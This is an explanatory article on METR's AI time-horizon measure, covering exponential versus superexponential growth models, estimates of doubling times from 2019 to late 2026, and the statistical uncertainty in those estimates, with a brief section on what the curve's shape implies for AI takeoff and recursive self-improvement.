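# Exponential versus superexponential growth in AI time horizons as evidence about takeoff

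## What is a time horizon, and what would superexponential growth look like?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one hour. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated horizons for 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

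Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. Newer models lie above the original trend line, and people disagree about which curve they follow. The doubling time may have dropped once and then held steady, in which case growth is still exponential but faster. Or it may keep shrinking, which would make growth superexponential and lead to very different forecasts within a few years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart for signs that progress is tapering off or speeding up.

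### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with how long tasks take people. Its first task suite, TH1, held 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning research problems, and the other 66 were single steps that take a few seconds each. In one of these, the person identifies which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds. In a task of about an hour, the person writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the person speeds up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors.

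For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than they would an ordinary average. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task.

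When a task has no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long a person would need. This happens most often with the longest tasks. The TH1.1 suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. The part of the scale that matters most for the newest models is therefore based largely on estimates.

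Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, scored the runs automatically and converted each score to a success or a failure. Success rates fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the average success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, suggests that this is because agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single step needs.

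For each agent, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

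The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15. These figures imply a β close to 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success. On the same curve, the model has a one-in-five chance of completing a four-hour task.

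The choice of threshold affects the level of the horizon more than the shape of its growth. If β were the same for every agent, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double together. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a version of the model with one shared β predicted held-out results better than METR's original version on all but one of 12 measures. Higher thresholds would help measure reliability, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

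Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also give the measure an exact general definition. Let p(t) be the probability that an AI succeeds at a task drawn at random from those with human time t, and suppose that p falls steadily as t rises. The q-time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q. The same AI would have a different horizon on a different pool of tasks. The definition doesn't involve release dates. Analysts use those only when they plot the horizons over time, so the fitting procedure doesn't bias the points towards an exponential.

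The scale itself may be uneven, though. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data instead, difficulty for AIs hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and was close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's ability improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would double faster between 2 and 30 minutes than outside that range.

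### What a ten-hour horizon means

The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. The calculation ignores the time the agent spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the organisation's current estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a short task also doesn't make it a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

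A 50% success rate at a given task length can also hide considerable variation between tasks. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes under TH1. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends partly on how often a single attempt works and partly on which tasks the model can do at all.

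Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are closer to new hires or freelancers than to experienced members of a team. In one experiment by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. An AI with a horizon of one working day is therefore far from being able to do an employee's day of work, which also tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score.

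METR has since extended the measure with a new task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models in November 2026.

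### Exponential growth and the step change

Let H₀ be the horizon at the start and D the doubling time. Under exponential growth the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so this formula appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model above the earlier line suggests faster progress, but that noise in the estimate can also put it there.

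A step change is a single switch from one constant doubling time to a shorter one. On the logarithmic chart it appears as two straight lines that meet at a kink. If the doubling time is D₁ up to a date t₁ and D₂ afterwards, the horizon at a later date t is H₀ × 2^(t₁/D₁ + (t − t₁)/D₂). Growth is exponential on both sides of the kink, so an analyst needs enough data from before the kink to detect it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had little statistical power to detect a break in one of the benchmarks it searched for an acceleration, because it had only about a year of earlier results.

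### Superexponential growth

Superexponential growth has a doubling time that goes on shrinking, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards all the way along. There are many such curves. The simplest rule for producing one is that each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the doubling before, with r less than 1. If the first doubling takes D, the second takes rD, the third r²D, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum

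T(n) = D + rD + r²D + … + r^(n−1)D

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term along by one place. Subtracting the result from the original sum then cancels everything except the first term and the last, which leaves (1 − r) × T(n) = D − r^n D, and so

T(n) = D(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches D/(1 − r), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite stretch of calendar time. If r = 1, every doubling takes D and growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

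If a 1-hour horizon first doubles in 4 months and growth is exponential, it doubles six times in 24 months and reaches 64 hours. If instead r = 0.9, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and their total approaches 4/0.1, or 40 months. Setting T(n), the time taken by the first n doublings, to 24 gives 0.9^n = 0.4, so n is about 8.7. The horizon after two years is then about 2^8.7, or 415 hours, more than six times the exponential figure. Sixteen months later, the formula gives an infinite horizon.

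The table compares these two curves with a third, in which the doubling time drops abruptly from 4 months to 2 at month 12. All horizons are in hours.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Step change | Superexponential, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 18 | 23 | 64 | 51 |
| 24 | 64 | 512 | 415 |
| 36 | 512 | 32,768 | 3.8 million |

After a year, the superexponential horizon is only about 30% above the exponential one, which is small compared with the error in a typical estimate. Under TH1.1, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, ran from 170 to 729 minutes. A step change is harder to distinguish from superexponential growth. In the rows from month 12 to month 24, it stays within about 25% of the superexponential curve, but by month 36 the two differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

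The fixed-fraction rule is a hyperbola in disguise. Write T for the limit D/(1 − r) and s for the time still left before it. After n doublings the time left is

s = T − D(1 − r^n)/(1 − r) = T × r^n

so each doubling uses up the same share of whatever time remains, a tenth of it when r = 0.9. The horizon at that point is H₀ × 2^n. Let k = ln 2/ln(1/r), which is the power that turns 1/r into 2. Then 2^n equals (1/r^n)^k, and 1/r^n is T/s, which gives

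H = H₀ × (T/s)^k

The horizon is a constant divided by the time left raised to a power k. With r = ½, k is 1 and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, so halving the time left doubles the horizon. With r = 0.9, k is about 6.58. In the example, 16 of the 40 months remain at month 24, and (40/16)^6.58 again gives 415 hours.

The doubling time can keep shrinking without the horizon ever becoming infinite. If the first doubling takes D, the second D/2, the third D/3 and so on, growth is superexponential, but the total time grows without limit, so the horizon is finite on every date. The same is true if the doubling time falls towards a floor of, say, one month. The prediction that the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date comes from assuming that each doubling takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before, for ever, which no set of observed horizons could confirm.

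The formula also gives horizons too long to measure well before month 40. At 167 working hours to a month, the 3.8 million hours at month 36 are nearly 1,900 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody can time a person on such a task, and METR called its TH1.1 estimates unreliable from 16 hours upwards. Under the definition, an infinite horizon means that the success curve never drops to 50%, however long the task. An AI could in principle reach that point, and some forecasters argue that growth must become superexponential for this reason, but a benchmark without long enough tasks could not show that an AI had reached it.

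Small differences in r greatly change the date of the limit. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the limit comes at 80 months with r = 0.95 and at about 27 months with r = 0.85. After two years, the horizon is roughly 124 hours in the first case and 18,400 hours in the second, although the second doubling takes 3.8 months in the first case and 3.4 in the second, a difference of about twelve days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, for AI forecasts in general, past observations are noisy and a slight change in the acceleration can greatly alter when things happen.

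### Takeoff, and why the shape matters

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. This could take many years, which is called a gradual takeoff, or anywhere from months to a few years, which is called a fast one. The warnings that draw the most attention assume it will take closer to months than years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The article adds that many premises behind such warnings are hotly contested, and that even most people who worry about extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

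A feedback loop links takeoff to the shape of the curve. As Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so the next, more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to report indicators of RSI.

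If each generation of models doubles the horizon and cuts the wait for the next generation by a tenth, doubling times follow the fixed-fraction rule with r = 0.9. A strong enough loop would thus bend the horizon chart upward, which is why people look for a bend. Inferring a loop from a bend is less certain, because doubling times can also shrink when companies spend more or find a better way to train models without any help from AI. Doubling times can also hold steady while AI speeds up research, if each doubling takes more research than the last and the extra effort only keeps pace.

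People still draw the inference, sometimes from a single point. After the release of GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for the model on the forum LessWrong, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that this seemed strong evidence against the superexponential model in AI 2027, a widely read fast-takeoff scenario from the AI Futures Project. That model's curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. The result did count against that curve, but a superexponential with r closer to 1 could have passed through 25 minutes.

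By November 2026, the debate was about whether a recent jump in AI capabilities was a single step or the start of an upward bend in the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses a chart of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. He grants that the public models alone are consistent with one step, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that this no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He writes that charts of a coming fast takeoff often rest on METR's horizons, while records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work indicate that the tasks it can handle there are far shorter than those horizons.

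## Did the doubling time shorten in 2024 and 2025, and has it kept shortening?

By METR's measurements, time horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before. The evidence that the doubling time has kept shrinking is much weaker. The estimates are easiest to judge in the order they appeared, because each covered different years, models or tasks.

### From seven months to 89 days

In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. A check in the same paper showed little sign of a large change. Kwa and colleagues excluded the tasks that take a few seconds, which they had written to measure models from before 2023, and found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 alone was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

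Growth looked somewhat faster by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to then, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. AI companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and he had seen reasonable arguments that this would speed up growth much more. On those arguments, horizons might have reached 8 hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

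The doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 come from separate years, so they directly compare an earlier pace with a later one. But the comparison relies on few models, because METR's TH1 data include only 17 that were the best available when they came out, spread over almost seven years. METR later calculated a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024 on the TH1 tasks, which is shorter than either of ryan_greenblatt's yearly figures. METR's figure and his can both be right, because METR's calculation included Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three months after his post, and a trend line fitted to both years can be steeper than each year's own line if the horizon jumped between the years.

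In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the TH1.1 suite and calculated doubling times for three periods. The table shows these doubling times beside those from the older suite, with METR's intervals in brackets where it gave them.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
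| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1.1 figure since 2019 is a hybrid, because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old values.

The clearest sign of a speed-up is in the row for 2023. The TH1 interval included the long-run figure of 196 days, so the data were compatible with no change, but the TH1.1 interval ends at 161 days. This firmer result came with the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so it depends on the new suite being better, as METR believes it is. METR gave no interval for the most striking figure in the table, 89 days.

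Errors in the human times probably don't explain the drop. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, which raises the trend line without making it steeper. An error changes the slope only if its proportional size varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but only METR's unpublished data could test this.

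### Overlapping periods

The falling doubling times in the TH1.1 column (196, 131 and 89 days) don't establish that the doubling time kept shortening, because each period contains the next. Models from 2024 and 2025 count towards all three figures, so a single burst of fast growth at the end lowers all of them, with the largest effect on the figure for the latest period.

A single drop in the doubling time can produce shorter averages for later starting years, even if the doubling time doesn't shorten again. If the doubling time had been seven months until the end of 2023 and three months from then on, the average up to November 2025 would be 5.1 months counting from January 2019, 3.7 months from January 2023 and 3 months from January 2024. METR's figures for the same starting years are 6.4, 4.3 and 2.9 months. They fall in the same order but differ somewhat from the example, partly because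 METR fits a line through all the points instead of averaging between the two ends.

Periods that don't overlap make a better test. The next table lists models that each set a new record, with the doubling time implied by each step. This is the time between the two releases divided by the number of doublings between their horizons. The values for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are Lee's rounded figures, the value for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower limit, and the rest come from METR's January data.

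| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 1.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 4.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6 months |
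| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | at most 5 months |

The last column falls, rises and falls again. Growth was fastest between February and April 2025, slowed for the rest of that year and then sped up sharply in early 2026. The steps between single models are far too noisy to show whether the underlying doubling time shrank steadily.

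The older TH1 data show how much one model can change the estimated doubling time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 173 minutes. Measured from o3's 94 minutes, the doubling time was about eight months, slower than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month with a horizon of 289 minutes, which shortened the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months. Someone who looked at the chart between the two releases could reasonably have concluded that the acceleration was over.

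The growth rate also depends on where the trend line starts. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version, so a line that starts in 2024 leaves out a flat stretch that a line starting in 2023 includes. Horizons then rose through the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found would have made growth look unusually fast. The uneven scale can't explain the growth since o1, because the best models have been above that range since then.

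### The 2026 models

The first months of 2026 did the most to persuade people that growth was speeding up again. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes her January forecast, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a time horizon of about 5 hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Her forecast required about 2.3 doublings over the year, and more than half of them had happened before the end of February.

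The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also exceptionally uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value were at the lower end, the model would be no improvement over its predecessor. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, raised the record time horizon to at least 16 hours. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May, along with its warning about values above 16 hours. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon estimate.

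If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes had kept doubling every 196 days, the record in early April would have been about 8.6 hours. Doubling every 131 days would have brought it to about 11 hours, and every 89 days to about 15. A 16-hour horizon for Mythos would therefore be close to the 89-day trend, with no further shortening of the doubling time. But TH1.1 could not distinguish 16 hours from 30, so it could no longer show whether the doubling time shortened again in the spring of 2026. If the true value was 30 hours, the average doubling time since November was less than two months.

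METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method on 3 March 2026, which affected its measurements. The 89-day figure predates the correction, so it is not exactly comparable with METR's calculations from the later values.

### The November 2026 estimate

Extending the record required longer tasks. In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reportedly found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) on the TH1.1 and TH2 tasks combined. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The same account gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. That is close to the TH1.1 figure since 2023, but the paper that introduced the chart gave seven months.

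Whether 110 days is a slowdown from 89 depends on which years the two figures cover. If both start in 2024, the November figure covers the same two years as the January one, plus most of a third year. Under superexponential growth, the newer models should then have lowered the average. Suppose each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling time averaged 89 days between January 2024 and November 2025. By September 2026, the average since January 2024 would have fallen to about 65 days. An estimate of 110 days would be hard to reconcile with shrinkage that strong, though it could be consistent with a much weaker trend.

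Such a comparison wouldn't establish a slowdown either. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the tasks changed. Adding TH2 could easily have raised it by as much. The simplest interpretation is that growth sped up once, around 2024, and has kept roughly the same pace since.

If the November figure starts in 2023 instead, it should be compared with 131 days, and the doubling time has shortened. Some of that shortening would occur without any further change in pace. In the earlier example with one step from seven months to three, the average since January 2023 falls from 3.7 months when the data end in November 2025 to 3.5 months when they end in September 2026, because the slow year of 2023 counts for less as the period gets longer. The fall from 131 days to 110, or from 4.3 months to 3.6, is larger than that, but smaller than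 the change from 165 days to 131 that came with the move to TH1.1.

None of these figures shows whether growth departs from an exponential. METR did compare an exponential with a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better, but the comparison included no models from after March 2025, so it missed most of the growth in question.

The gap between 89 and 110 days also has little effect on forecasts. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, the best models would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in February 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days and in May 2027 if it doubles every 110. At the old pace of 196 days, they would get there in July 2028. In its 2025 paper, METR extended the trend as it looked then and projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The drop in doubling time from seven months has already brought the projected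 date forward by more than a year, whether or not the doubling time shortens further.

### The 80% horizon

All these doubling times refer to the 50% horizon, a threshold critics think is too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos, Gary Marcus writes that reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% success does not address it. He also rejects the claim that Mythos "broke" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. He argues that the claim holds only at 50% and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and even more at 95%.

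METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Among METR's critics, Marcus grants that the 80% chart has "the same general shape", with much lower values. Nathan Witkin thinks the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance, but in *Against the METR graph* he also accepts that models improve at a similar rate at 80%.

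The two horizons of individual models support this. tdo posted the figures for o3 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Naam read the 80% horizon of Mythos from METR's chart.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | at least 4 |

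The horizons at both thresholds grew roughly 16-fold in the about 13 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos. That is four doublings, or one about every three and a half months.

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and an error in the curve tends to affect both. The agreement does show that the curves have kept about the same steepness while moving towards longer tasks, so models have not gained on long tasks by becoming more erratic on short ones.

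The 80% series has one clear advantage for detecting an acceleration, given Marcus's point about room on the existing tasks, because four hours is well inside the range of TH1.1 while 16 hours is at its limit. The series bends upwards, but a change of task suite may explain most of the bend. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to 25 between February and August 2025, a doubling time of more than seven months, and then to 4 hours by April 2026, a doubling time of two and a half months. However, GPT-5's 25 minutes were measured on TH1 and Mythos's 4 hours on TH1.1, and the new suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, to about 39 minutes, the two doubling times would be roughly four months and three, and the remaining evidence of acceleration would depend on three models.

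As far as anyone has measured, the success threshold makes little difference to how fast horizons double, so Marcus's objection to it does not undermine the speed-up of 2024. The threshold does matter a great deal, though, for what a given horizon means in practice. A person who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot tolerate that failure rate. On a success curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. Those last two values are extrapolations from the curve. METR has not measured horizons at either level, so its expectation that they are growing at the same rate is untested.

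## How uncertain is each horizon estimate?

METR's 95% intervals often run from half the estimated horizon to twice it, and they are even wider for the newest models. How much this uncertainty affects conclusions about the shape of growth depends on whether the errors vary with task length.

### Level errors and length-dependent errors

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor is a level error. It changes the date on which AI reaches a given horizon but not how fast horizons grow. If horizons double every 110 days, a twofold error shifts that date by 110 days and a tenfold error shifts it by about a year.

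Suppose instead that the error depends on task length, so that METR records the right times for one-hour tasks but 15 hours for tasks that really take 10. When the true horizon rises from one hour to 10, which is 3.3 doublings, the measured horizon rises from one hour to 15, which is 3.9 doublings. The measured doubling time is therefore 15% too short.

Let γ be the percentage by which the measured horizon rises when the true horizon rises by 1%. The measured doubling time is then the true one divided by γ. A level error has γ = 1, so it leaves the doubling time unchanged. If γ is 1.2 at every length, growth looks faster than it is but still looks exponential. Exponential growth looks superexponential only if γ rises with task length, for example because METR overestimates the lengths of only the tasks above eight hours. If γ falls with task length, the error can hide a real acceleration.

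METR calculates each interval by randomly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts many times, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have differed with another set of similar tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 METR note by Alexander Barry, describes the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision in the analysis, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours.

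All models attempt the same tasks, so they share some of this error. A suite that happened to contain easy tasks at every length would raise all the horizons together, which is a level error. If only its four-hour tasks were unusually easy, only models with horizons near four hours would get inflated estimates, and the chart would show a bump there.

### Errors in the human times

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in the human times barely changed the doubling times but moved the horizons much more. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at 110 days per doubling. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. An increase is expected because METR's average leaves out these attempts, and a person who gives up after six hours shows that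 the task can take longer than that. Confidence intervals widened by only 14%. On this evidence, errors in the human times mostly shift the horizons up or down and have little effect on the doubling time.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss also describes this error as a shift in level, which changes forecast dates by no more than about a year. METR's alternative analyses often lengthen the 80% horizon, by up to 100%, so the estimates span a factor of about 20.

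Failed attempts matter far more in direct comparisons of AI with people. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants, which is where the two success curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference in slope between the AI and human curves could alone produce a gap this large. If the AI's curve has slope β and the human curve a shallower slope b, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by β/(β − b) doublings. When b is 72% of β, that is about 3.6 doublings, so a doubling time of 6.8 months for the horizon becomes 1.9 months for the crossing point. The crossing point is a different quantity from METR's horizon, so its faster growth doesn't show that METR's doubling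 time is wrong.

Some errors in the human times do depend on task length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version. It also argues that a task that takes between 1 and 10 hours and one that takes between 1 and 100 would get about the same measured time, if METR obtained a time for both. Presumably few people finish attempts that last much longer than a day. Measured times would then be too short for the longest tasks, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

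The only bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. This would work in the same direction, because their faster times would make those tasks look too short. If the people who attempted ten-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who attempted one-hour tasks, a task with a recorded time of ten hours would take the slower group 15 hours, and a measured doubling time of 110 days would really be about 94 days.

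Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated, just as the top marks in an exam usually reflect some luck. Completing these tasks raises a model's estimated horizon too much.

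To estimate how much noise in the human times affects the horizons, METR added extra noise, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut that of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That exact figure is unreliable, because when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a cruder test, METR capped the human times at eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain the long horizons.

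Noise of this kind can create a false bend in the trend even when the average doubling time is robust. The correction changes the average doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 10%, from about 4.5 months to about 5. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. If the older model's estimate stays at 320 minutes, the correction raises the implied doubling time between the two from about two months to nearly five. That would remove the jump that made growth seem to speed up in early 2026.

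### The ceiling of the task suite

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The model's results on shorter tasks still rule out a very low horizon, but little evidence rules out a high one. The interval therefore runs from 5.3 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the 12-hour estimate, to 66 hours, a factor of 5.5 above it.

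There are too few long tasks to reliably distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 66-hour one. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies that the fitted curve has a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks and a model with a 66-hour horizon at 61%, a difference that luck could easily account for. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

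Adding longer tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was too long for even the new suite to measure, so METR could give only a lower limit.

Extending the task suite further would be expensive. Lee calculates that one timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays its human participants at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt it. If METR relied on expert estimates for the lengths of most of the longer tasks in TH2, those lengths are noisier than timed ones. The new suite could then measure longer horizons, but with larger errors at the long end, where an upward bend in the trend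 would have to appear.

### The choice of curve

Near the ceiling, the estimate also depends on the formula that METR fits to the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this fitting step. Its software chose the horizon h and the slope β to match the data, but it also penalised large values of β (a technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat.

The effect of a flatter curve depends on how strong the model is. A strong model's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it succeeds more than half the time. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. A weak model's results come mostly from tasks longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve makes the estimate too short. The mistake therefore tended to lower early horizons and raise recent ones, which made growth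 look too fast.

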